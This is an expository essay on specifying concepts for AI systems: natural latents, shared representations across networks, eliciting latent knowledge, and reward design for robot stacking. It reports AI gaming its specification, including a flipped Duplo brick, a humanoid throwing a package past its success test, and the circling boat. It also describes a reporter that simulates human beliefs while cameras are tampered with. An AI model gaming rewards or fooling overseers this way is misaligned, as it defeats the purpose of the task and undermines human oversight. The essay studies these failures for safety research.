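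Real cases are nearly always approximate like this, and a version of the theorem measures the errors in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. She starts out considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

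According to the theorem, anyone who knows the bias can work out the majority with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The 0.058 can be checked roughly. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the majority is in real doubt for only about 6% of possible biases. The uncertainty for those biases is about 1 bit, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

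The majority isn't a natural latent. Heads would win with a bias of 0.6 or 0.9, so someone who knows only that heads won can still learn about the second batch by looking at the first. The bias is much closer to being a natural latent, since both batches give nearly the same estimate of it.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some value can be determined with certainty from either observation, and the observations are independent once that value is known. Suppose half the vessels in a shop have handles, half are heatproof, and the two features go together in 90% of cases. Neither feature can be inferred with certainty from the other, so only a constant is exactly redundant, and a constant leaves 0.53 bits of dependence between the features unexplained. "Has a handle" could serve as an approximate latent, but someone who knew only whether a vessel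 was heatproof would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A category with dozens of typical features may be a better latent, because any half of the features could be enough to identify it.

Researchers have tried the theory on few everyday concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that Wentworth and Lorell keep using gases, dogs, trees and coins as examples and rarely discuss anything like friendship or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness. One reader doubted that "chair" would pass, because stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another asked about honesty. An ant trap deceives ants, but people don't call it dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard ants as partners in communication. Designers who want an honest chatbot need a concept like this,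 and it's unclear which observations would correspond to the two regions of gas.

### Same predictions, different parts

Wentworth and Lorell present their theorem as a response to a problem that W. V. Quine made famous. Two models can make identical predictions about everything observable and still have completely different internal structures. In Quine's best-known illustration of a related point, a linguist hears the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", because the two are always present together.

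The theorem limits how far two models can differ when a natural latent exists. But it treats variables as equivalent if each determines the other, as "a rabbit is here" and "undetached rabbit parts are here" do. So the linguist can't use it to work out which one the speaker means. The difference would matter if a system were rewarded for each gavagai, because the system might count one rabbit or thousands of parts.

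Other critics draw on the philosophy of physics. To calculate the entropy of a classical gas, physicists divide its possible states into cells and count them, but the laws of motion don't determine the size of the cells. Choosing a size means choosing how much detail to ignore, which is called coarse-graining. The critics argue that this choice depends on the observer, so any summary that relies on it isn't simply a feature of the gas. Wentworth maintains that a gas's energy, volume and number of particles summarize everything that any mind, even an alien or superintelligent one, could use to predict the gas after a short time.

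The entropy example seems weaker than the critics suggest, because a different cell size only adds a constant to the entropy of a given gas and doesn't change its temperature. Their argument about the choice of what to predict is stronger. The velocities of individual molecules still matter over a billionth of a second, and the container may leak over several years. The theorem doesn't settle this choice either, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already divide their observations in the same way. *Abstractions are not Natural* also argues that abstractions depend on the observer.

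The critics argue that AI systems seem to acquire human concepts because they learn from human data. People photograph what interests them, with cameras designed for light that humans can see, and write about the same things. A model trained only on cosmological data might have no concept of a flower. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a middle position, comparing shared concepts to the similar body shapes that sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs evolved separately. Similar environments and pressures produce similar results, but a change in architecture or training could produce something else. If this is right, designers can use shared concepts in today's systems but should check for them again in new ones.

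### Do separate networks learn the same concepts?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, the researchers listed the ten other images that a vision network represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that image's caption. They scored the two models' similarity by the proportion of images in the first list whose captions appeared in the second. More capable language models scored higher.

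In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more images. With 1,024, their main pair of networks scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbors out of ten (chance would give about 0.01). With 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. A car's nearest neighbor in a small collection may be the only other car, but in a large one the vision network may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

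Agreement stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of images as neighbors instead of the nearest ten. So the networks seem to share broad categories but arrange their members differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the difference. Even for broad categories, agreement was incomplete. When the researchers compared how networks arranged whole categories relative to each other, the correlation was 0.79 between vision and language models and 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision networks.

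Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that on some measures wider networks look more alike even when they are unrelated, and that deeper networks have more layers to compare, which makes a good match by chance more likely. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions to measure the scores produced by chance, then corrected for this in 204 pairs of networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbors.

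Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so this agreement is coarse too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such conflicts to the strictness of the tests. The original hypothesis requires the strictest kind of agreement, but shared neighbors are evidence only for one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds more agreement about relations between items than about geometry.

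These tests don't show whether the shared structure comes from the world or from human data. *Reality and Practice* (2026) argues that the endpoint in Huh and colleagues' own analysis is a statistic about which observations occur together in the data, so the Platonic interpretation doesn't follow. Models of small molecules provide some evidence that the structure comes from the world, because they also become more alike as they improve, even when they learn from different datasets and describe molecules in different formats. People's choices of what to photograph can't explain this, although people chose and produced the chemical data too.

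Even if two networks represent their inputs alike, they may use those representations differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two representations are the same apart from rotation and scale. The models' representations scored 0.875 in the layers before the models reached a decision and 0.274 in the layers after it. Designers who found a human-like concept of a flower inside a network would still have to test whether the network used it to choose actions.

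## The diamond in the vault: extending a category to unfamiliar cases

A network with a good internal concept of a diamond might still give false answers about diamonds. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI controls many devices that protect a diamond from thieves.

The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But a predictor that got the footage right would presumably have represented the tampering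 somewhere in its computations.

To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People can label only easy cases for it, such as when a much weaker AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

### Translator or simulator

At least two reporters would get every easy case right. A direct translator finds whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond's location and converts it into a yes or no. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. If the diamond is gone but someone has tampered with the camera well enough to fool people, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The labels on the easy cases fit both reporters, just as emeralds seen before 2030 fit both green and grue.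 If people mislabel even a few of the easy cases, the simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Designers could penalize complicated reporters during training, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor keeps track of individual atoms, the dictionary could be longer than the model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each penalty they considered, although they thought a penalty on computing time might still work with the right training data.

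Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Even if the labels are perfect during training, any training method that doesn't favor some equally capable systems over others may produce the simulator if the people or programs supplying the labels would make mistakes in some situation outside training. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals. ARC, which published the vault scenario, describes one such line of research in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem can arise without any mismatch between human and machine categories.

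### A guarantee that people could reuse

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint and colleagues asked what would follow if someone found a way to train a trustworthy reporter. They called such a method automated ontology identification. They assumed that the question put to the reporter has a true yes-or-no answer in every case under consideration. They also assumed that the reporter never wrongly answers "yes", though it may wrongly answer "no", and that it answers "yes" to at least one case beyond the easy ones that people labeled.

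The last two assumptions are each easy to satisfy alone. A reporter that always answers "no" never gives a false "yes", and one that answers at random will say "yes" to something new. Together they lead to a surprising result:

1. Train a reporter on the easy cases. It answers "yes" to some new case.
2. Since it never says "yes" wrongly, this answer is as good as a human label, so add it to the training data.
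3. Train a new predictor and a new reporter on the larger set. The new reporter answers "yes" to some case outside that set.
4. Keep all the reporters, and answer "yes" whenever any of them does. The combination never says "yes" wrongly either.
5. Repeat. As long as people can keep finding suitable predictors, the process has no reason to stop until it has settled every case.

Flint and colleagues find this hard to believe, because people often have to revise a category when they meet something unfamiliar. Flint describes a paragliding event whose organizers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. When a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license, the organizers could have put the pilot in either group, and they decided by considering what the event needed. A reporter that settled every such case in advance would seem to need knowledge of human values,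 but it's unclear where that knowledge would have come from, since the labels only answered factual questions like the one about the diamond. A reporter that knew when to stop extending the category would need that knowledge too, because people have most reason to revise a category when it no longer serves their goals.

One reader objected that the argument first assumes every case has a true answer, which should exclude cases like the foreign pilot, where people have to make a decision. It later requires the reporter to answer those cases anyway. This objection seems right to me. If those cases are excluded, a reporter that settles all the rest would be impressive, but it wouldn't need information about how people would revise their categories.

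### A mirrored dog and a mirrored diamond

In Flint's best example, a robot performs surgery on a pet dog. The owner will approve any plan if the answer to "is the dog healthy?" would be "yes" afterward. One plan would turn the dog's body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work normally. But many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, so the mirrored dog couldn't live on any food on Earth and would starve. An owner who didn't know about handed molecules would find nothing wrong at the autopsy.

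If the plan mirrored the diamond in the vault instead, nobody would mind. Moving or turning either object is harmless, so a reporter should learn to ignore position and orientation. It should also ignore mirroring for the diamond but not for the dog. Flint thinks the reporter would have to know what people value about each object to tell these cases apart.

Some of what the reporter lacks is ordinary biology. Flint points out that asking "will the dog be able to eat food from Earth?" would expose the problem, if anyone thought to ask. But the reporter would also need the information that an owner who asks about a dog's health cares whether it can eat. "Values" may be too grand a word for this, but the reporter couldn't learn it from a list of normal organs.

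Flint and colleagues didn't prove that automated ontology identification is impossible. They say they found no formal contradiction, and they didn't show that the repeated process would ever finish. One reader gave an example in which it doesn't. A program that recognizes essays about astrology starts with essays of up to 100,000 characters, and each round extends it to essays with one more blank space at the end. The program improves forever but learns only to ignore blank spaces.

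The guarantee of no false "yes" is also fragile. If each round had an independent 99% chance of adding no false label, the chance of having none would be about 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. Flint suggested training several reporters on different sensors and accepting only the answers they all give. This helps if their mistakes are independent, but reporters that learned from the same easy cases may all be wrong on the same hard ones.

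### Labels that add nothing

Several readers answered that repetition can't create information. If the first reporter has already learned everything the labels imply, its answers contain no new information for the next one.

For example, suppose people label vessel 5 on the shelf of forty a cup and vessel 30 a bowl, and the designers assume that a single boundary separates the cups from the bowls. The last cup could be any vessel from 5 to 29. A cautious program labels a vessel only if it would get the same label under all 25 possible boundaries, so it labels vessels 1 to 4 cups and 31 to 40 bowls, and leaves 6 to 29 unlabeled. Adding these 14 labels to the training data rules out none of the 25 boundaries, so a second round labels no more vessels.

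*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) proves a theorem of this type for classifiers that work on a network's internal representation of images. The classifier labels an image only if every rule that fits the known labels and doesn't change too abruptly between similar images would give it the same label. Adding these labels to the training data doesn't change the set of possible rules.

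The theorem doesn't quite refute Flint's process, because it holds the representation fixed. Flint's process trains a new predictor in each round, perhaps on different sensor data, and a new predictor might represent something that the old one missed. Flint also agrees that repetition shouldn't work, and considers this a reason to doubt that any method could offer both guarantees. But the shelf program does offer both for one round. It never makes a mistake if the single-boundary assumption is true, and it goes well beyond its two labels. It can't go further every round, so the assumption that a method can do so seems to be the one to give up.

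### Classifiers that decline to answer

A selective classifier is one that may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study how much coverage, the share of cases it answers, such a classifier must give up for greater accuracy. As *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) explains, they found that no classifier guaranteed never to be wrong can answer more cases than one using the shelf program's strategy. The guarantee holds only if the true rule is among those the classifier considers, and *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) points out that the strategy can result in answering no cases.

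The mirrored dog shows why the choice of rules matters. If none of the rules mentions handedness, they may all classify the mirrored dog as healthy, and the classifier will confidently label it healthy. If the rules include every conceivable condition, such as "healthy unless facing north-east", some of them will give conflicting results for almost any new dog, and the classifier will hardly ever give an answer. To get useful answers, designers have to include handedness and leave out compass direction. This partly answers Flint's question about where the knowledge of values comes from, since some of it can come from the designers' choice of rules even if the labels contain none.

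Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, consider test cases that may be nothing like the training data. Their example is a system that learned to find abnormalities in lung scans before 2019 and is then given scans of people with COVID-19. Their method trains a classifier, then searches for a second one that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees on many of the new cases, and gives no answer where the two differ. In one experiment, they trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A version of the method was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

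The method needs the new cases in advance, though not their labels. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that it rarely declines to answer on familiar cases, but they can't set a fixed limit on how often it declines on unfamiliar ones, because declining nearly all of them is sometimes correct.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to policies that imitate an expert. The policy continues only while a small group of alternative policies, all consistent with the training data, would take the same action. For example, a car trained only on dry roads could pull over in a blizzard. A policy that always stops would be safe but useless, so the method must also rarely stop in the training environment. The guarantee requires recordings of the states an expert passes through in the new environment, which a vault designer couldn't supply for plans that no human expert understands.

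An ordinary neural network gives an output for every input unless someone builds in a way for it to abstain. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how a network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a simple formula in each. The outermost regions extend indefinitely, so the network applies the same formula even far from any training example. Extrapolation can be reliable under strong assumptions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves error bounds for very smooth functions, and the smoothness determines how far beyond the data the bounds hold. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a category isn't smooth, so these bounds don't apply to it.

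AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses Armstrong's work on extending categories to unfamiliar cases instead of declining to apply them. One example is how to extend "mass" after learning about relativity. Physicists have used the word for two quantities in relativity, one of which grows with speed, so there may be more than one sensible extension.

### Aiming for clear cases

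Another reply to Flint is that the reporter doesn't need to settle every case. It could answer "ambiguous" when uncertain, and the planner could choose only plans that get a clear "yes". Grinding the diamond to dust and leaving the dust in the vault might be a borderline case of keeping it safe, but no sensible plan to protect the diamond requires that. Similarly, if the reporter treats all mirroring as ambiguous, the dog's owner loses nothing by avoiding it.

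Christiano and colleagues similarly think that an AI doesn't need the right answer in cases where it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, because something has already gone wrong by then. When a category is unclear, they would ask how the object came about. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece while its owner is out of the room. People may disagree about whether it's the same chair, but the explanation "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is plainly false.

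A planner that aims for clear cases needs a narrow category. The essay *conservative concept* illustrates this with numbers. If someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, the simplest guess is "all odd numbers", which also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and much narrower. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still but useless for finding new members. An AI that had seen five good burritos could use a category like the second to make a sixth. The hope is that a narrow category would exclude poisoned burritos even if nobody had shown the AI an example of each poison.

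### What the scoring rule pays for

Whether a planner aims for clear cases depends on how much reward it gets for doubtful ones. Suppose an agent has to stock a vault with diamonds, and a model scores each stone from 0 to 1. A clear diamond costs 1 and scores 1. A pebble with a thick diamond coating costs 0.3 and scores 0.4. If the reward is the sum of the scores, a budget of 1 buys either one clear diamond, for a reward of 1, or three coated pebbles, for a reward of 1.2. So the agent buys pebbles, just as the kitchen robot chose two doubtful vessels over a clear cup.

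A cutoff at 0.35 makes this worse. Every pebble passes and earns a full point, so spending the budget on pebbles now earns 3.33 points. Raising the cutoff to 0.95 removes the incentive, because pebbles then earn nothing.

The last column of the table adds a glass fake that costs 0.2 and that the model wrongly scores at 0.97.

| Points from a budget of 1 | Clear diamonds | Coated pebbles | Glass fakes |
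|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 1 | 1.33 | 4.85 |
| One point above 0.35 | 1 | 3.33 | 5 |
| One point above 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The strict rule handles stones with doubtful scores, but not confident mistakes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists such mistakes among the reasons real selective classifiers fall short of the ideal. A confidence score may rank some wrong answers above some right ones, and then no cutoff can separate them. The agent will also look for the stones that are easiest to get and score just above 0.95. If it finds no stone above 0.95 early in training, every policy it tries earns 0, so the reward gives it nothing to learn from.

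Squaring the scores would be gentler. Each pebble would then earn 0.16 points, and the agent would earn only 0.53 points by spending its budget on pebbles. But if the price of a pebble fell to 0.1, that total would rise to 1.6, and the agent would prefer pebbles again.

Christiano (2016), in *To me, the most natural way*, suggests making whatever is most likely to be a burrito, given uncertainty about what "burrito" means, instead of whatever is most burrito-like. Suppose 0.4 is the probability that a coated pebble counts as a diamond. Because the uncertainty is about what "diamond" means, either all the pebbles count or none do, so three of them still give only a 40% chance of having any diamonds. An agent that maximizes this chance buys the clear diamond, while one that adds up the probabilities for separate stones still buys pebbles.

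Yudkowsky replied that maximizing a probability can also go wrong. If the AI has seen fresh burritos labeled as good and stale ones labeled as bad, it might make something far fresher than any real burrito. Or it might make a strange object whose appearance convinces people it must be a burrito. Such an object would pass a strict cutoff as easily as the glass fake does.

Checking how the agent got its result might catch some of these objects. *conservative concept* also recommends conservative plans, such as cooking a burrito from store-bought ingredients instead of building one with tiny machines. The AI would show any unusual step to a person before taking it. But the essay warns that a powerful enough search might find dangerous plans that still count as conservative.

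## The Lego brick: a hand-written test for "stacked"

Lego bricks lock together, so people rarely disagree about whether one is stacked on another. "Stacked" should therefore be easier to specify than a dog's health, and a programmer can try to define it geometrically. Popov, Heess and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried this in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). They trained a simulated robot arm with a three-fingered hand to pick up one Duplo brick (the large Lego size for small children) and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

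### Reached, grasped, stacked

The reward uses three points. The pinch point *p* is where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. The point *b* is roughly the center of the first brick. The target point *t* lies just above the second brick, where *b* will be once the first brick is in place. Three conditions follow:

- **Reached:** the pinch point is inside a box around the first brick. In symbols, |bₓ − pₓ| < Δₓ, and likewise for y and z.
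- **Grasped:** h > 3 cm, where h is the first brick's height above the table.
- **Stacked:** |dₓ| < Δ′ₓ, and likewise for y and z, where d is the displacement from *t* to *b* along the second brick's own axes. If the arm knocks the second brick, the box turns with it.

The brick counts as "grasped" when it is 3 cm up, whatever the fingers are doing, because Popov and colleagues reason that it can only be that high if the arm is holding it. It counts as "stacked" when its center is in the box, even if the studs aren't connected or the brick is still in the hand. An upside-down brick might pass too, because the formula ignores which way up the first brick is. Popov and colleagues suggest that a contact sensor on the second brick could test for stacking on a real robot, but their simulation used only the box.

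### Paying for progress

A reward of 1 for a stacked brick and 0 otherwise taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never stack one brick on another. Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards, which pay for progress towards the goal. Their fullest version pays one of these amounts at every step:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Stacked | 1 |
| Grasped but not stacked | 0.25 + 0.25 × (1 − tanh²(w₂ × distance from *b* to *t*)) |
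| Reached but not grasped | 0.125 |
| None of these | 0.125 × (1 − tanh²(w₁ × distance from *p* to *b*)) |

The expression 1 − tanh² equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly towards 0 as the distance grows. The constants w₁ and w₂ control how quickly it falls. Stacking the brick earns more reward than hovering with it just outside the box. An arm that hovered there for the whole attempt would earn less than 0.5 × 150 = 75, while an arm that stacked the brick after 40 steps would earn 110 from the remaining steps alone.

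With this reward the arm learned the task, and the best policies succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. When the researchers left out the graded reward for bringing the bricks together, the arm learned only to grasp.

They also report three failures from the design stage. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that didn't suit stacking. In another, it didn't stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The 3 cm rule may explain the second failure. Duplo bricks are about 2 cm tall, so a brick being lowered onto another drops below 3 cm just before it is in place, and for a moment it counts as neither grasped nor stacked.

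The third failure became well known, usually through retellings in which the designers rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face and the arm raised this face by turning the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues write only that the arm flipped the brick because the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick", without identifying the point. The retelling is plausible, since turning over a 2 cm brick raises its underside by 2 cm. Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming, where a system does what the specification literally rewards without producing the outcome its designers wanted.

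Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid shaping. They started each attempt at a random point in a successful attempt by an already trained arm, so the new arm often began with the brick almost in place. The plain 0-or-1 reward was then enough for every training run to produce a reliable policy within a million steps. *LEACL* (2026), which uses a language model to break long tasks into easier ones, reports more precise handling when the robot is rewarded only for success and the attempt ends there. Both methods remove the mistakes that shaping can introduce, but neither changes the definition of success.

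### Stacking cubes today

ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, includes a current version of the test in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*. A robot arm has to put a red cube on a green cube and let go. The red cube must be within 5 mm of the right height and nearly still, and the robot must not be grasping it. The test therefore rejects an object that is still in the robot's hand, which the 2017 formula accepted.

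The horizontal condition is looser than the comment in the code suggests. The comment says "within half of the cube size", which would be 2 cm for these 4 cm cubes, but the formula adds 5 mm to half the diagonal of a face, so the centers can be about 3.3 cm apart. A cube 3 cm off center along one side would normally fall, so the requirement to be still rules out most of the extra positions the formula allows. A robot that propped the cube up with the side of its gripper might still pass.

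A cube can count as "nearly still" even while turning at up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, per second. According to a programmer's note, the simulator reports fairly high rotation speeds for cubes that aren't really rotating, so a strict limit would have rejected good stacks.

The shaping resembles the 2017 version. The arm earns up to 2 points per step for approaching the cube, 4 to 5 for holding it, 6 to 7 once it is on top, and 8 for success, so each stage always gives more reward than the one before. Unlike the 2017 version, the code checks for a grasp directly instead of inferring it from height, so the arm doesn't lose its reward when it lowers the cube.

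A simple test doesn't make a task easy to learn. In *BuilderBench* (2025), a cube counts as in place if it is within 2 cm of its target, but none of the reinforcement learning algorithms tested succeeded on the more complex structures.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have often asked language models to write this kind of code. Eureka, a 2023 system, used GPT-4 to propose reward functions, trained a policy on each, and gave GPT-4 the training statistics so it could try again. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards were as good as human experts' in 83% of 29 environments.

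In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write rewards for 12 of ManiSkill's tabletop tasks and four simulated humanoid tasks. On the tabletop tasks, policies trained on human-written shaping rewards succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 87% for Eureka's method, also using GPT-5, and 90% for the new system. On the humanoid tasks, the success rate was 8% with human-written rewards and 42% with the new system.

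In these figures, an attempt counts as a success if it passes a test that people wrote. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 watch videos of the robots and rate how well they followed their instructions. One instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's method threw the package to the target instead, and still passed the success test. Across the four humanoid tasks, GPT-4.1's ratings of Eureka's policies averaged 0.47 out of 1.

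The new system raised the rating to 0.70 by showing GPT-5 images of what the robot had done. At one stage, when the humanoid was pushing the package with its torso, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact score of the hand with weaker contact, so the robot earned little for progress unless both hands were on the package. But GPT-5 was still writing only the shaping reward. The human-written success test stayed the same and would have accepted a thrown package.

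Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how often a single attempt by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was good enough. In one of their grid games, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping, 58.3% with the model's rewards and 100% with a human-written reward. The 58.3% is an average over reward functions of very different quality. In a game about avoiding lava, the model's rewards lowered success from 64% to 38%.

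One of the generated functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. Better models and fuller instructions help a lot. With both, first attempts by Claude Opus 5 averaged 91% on the key-and-door game, and those by DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 99.5%. On a harder game, though, DeepSeek's reached only 63%.

An older form of shaping rules out profitable circles altogether. The designer gives every state a score Φ, such as minus the distance to the goal, and pays

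F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. The first two payments, after discounting, add up to γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), because the terms for the state in between cancel. Over a long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. This is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so the shaping can't change which policy is best. Wang and colleagues point out that the models' rewards don't have this form and carry no such guarantee. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each extra shaping term gives the policy something else to exploit. Even perfect shaping of this type would not have protected the package, though, because it preserves whatever the success test rewards.

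### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether an imperfect reward can be safe from this kind of exploitation. They mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items, and an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own.

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

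J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. The definition allows ties, so two policies may have the same return under an unhackable proxy even when one has a higher true return.

Suppose a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because the one ignored room can never outweigh a difference in the others. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and none for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though two clean rooms are worth twice as much as one.

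The first proxy is safe only if the robot always finishes the rooms it chooses. Suppose one policy cleans just the attic, while another cleans the kitchen and has a 90% chance of cleaning the attic as well. The proxy gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

### Firm and loose stacks

The same thing happens when a test merges two outcomes, as a cut-off does when it gives a coated pebble a full point. Suppose a firmly stacked brick is worth 1, a loosely stacked one 0.8 and a failure 0, but the test gives 1 for either kind of stack. One policy stacks the brick firmly 85% of the time, another stacks it loosely 90% of the time, and both fail otherwise.

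| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stack, 85% of the time | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Loose stack, 90% of the time | 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.90 |

The firm policy is better, but training on the proxy favors the loose one even if it is only slightly more reliable. If the loose policy succeeds 90% of the time, this reversal occurs whenever the firm policy succeeds between 72% and 90% of the time.

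The reversal disappears if the robot can only choose outcomes that are certain. It then has three options, with true values of 1, 0.8 and 0 and proxy values of 1, 1 and 0. The proxy scores a firm stack and a loose one the same, but it never ranks a worse option above a better one. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a simplification of the true reward, meaning that it turns some differences between policies into ties but never reverses a difference or breaks a tie. The robot may still stack loosely, because the proxy doesn't favor the firm stack.

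Real robots slip, and most training methods make a policy choose partly at random, so outcomes are rarely certain. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows how much this matters. It assumes finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. Rewards depend only on what happens at the current step, and a policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. Under these assumptions, if a set of policies contains an open subset, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set must rank all its policies in the same order.

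A reward function is non-trivial if it gives at least two of the policies different values. A subset is open if every policy in it remains in it after any small enough change to its action probabilities. The set of all policies and the set of policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best both contain open subsets, so considering only good policies doesn't help.

A small change in how often a policy stacks the bricks firmly, stacks them loosely or fails can raise its proxy value while lowering its true value. A policy that stacks firmly 50% of the time, stacks loosely 30% and fails 20% has a true value of 0.74 and a proxy value of 0.80. If the odds shift to 40% firm, 41% loose and 19% failure, the proxy value rises to 0.81 but the true value falls to 0.728. If a policy can adjust these odds freely, some shift like this exists unless the proxy gives exactly 0.8 for a loose stack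 (or an equivalent reward on another scale).

Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable yet ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this holds only if the policies' visit counts, treated as points in space, don't all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. With only two policies, for example, if the true reward prefers one, a non-trivial proxy must either agree or reverse the order. The corrected theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. The test that merges the two stacks is hackable on every finite set that includes the firm and loose policies above.

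The theorem doesn't measure how much damage a proxy can do. If the proxy gave a loose stack 0.81 instead of 1, it would still be hackable, but no switch that raised the proxy value could lower the true value by more than 0.01. With the original proxy the limit is 0.2, and either loss might be acceptable for a stacking robot.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict for a related reason. It counts a reward for washing dishes as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though nobody expects a dishwashing robot to discover that policy. They cite experiments in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately built imperfect proxies, and optimization led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. So hacking is common with flawed proxies, but a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to it.

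### Low average error

Designers who learn a reward from examples usually judge it by its average error on test data. *DenseReward* (2026), for instance, reports an average error of 0.081 in predicting a robot's progress, compared with about 0.29 for general-purpose models. Lukas Fluri and colleagues have proved that a low average error doesn't guarantee good behavior. Designers care about regret, the difference in true value between the best available policy and the one that training produces.

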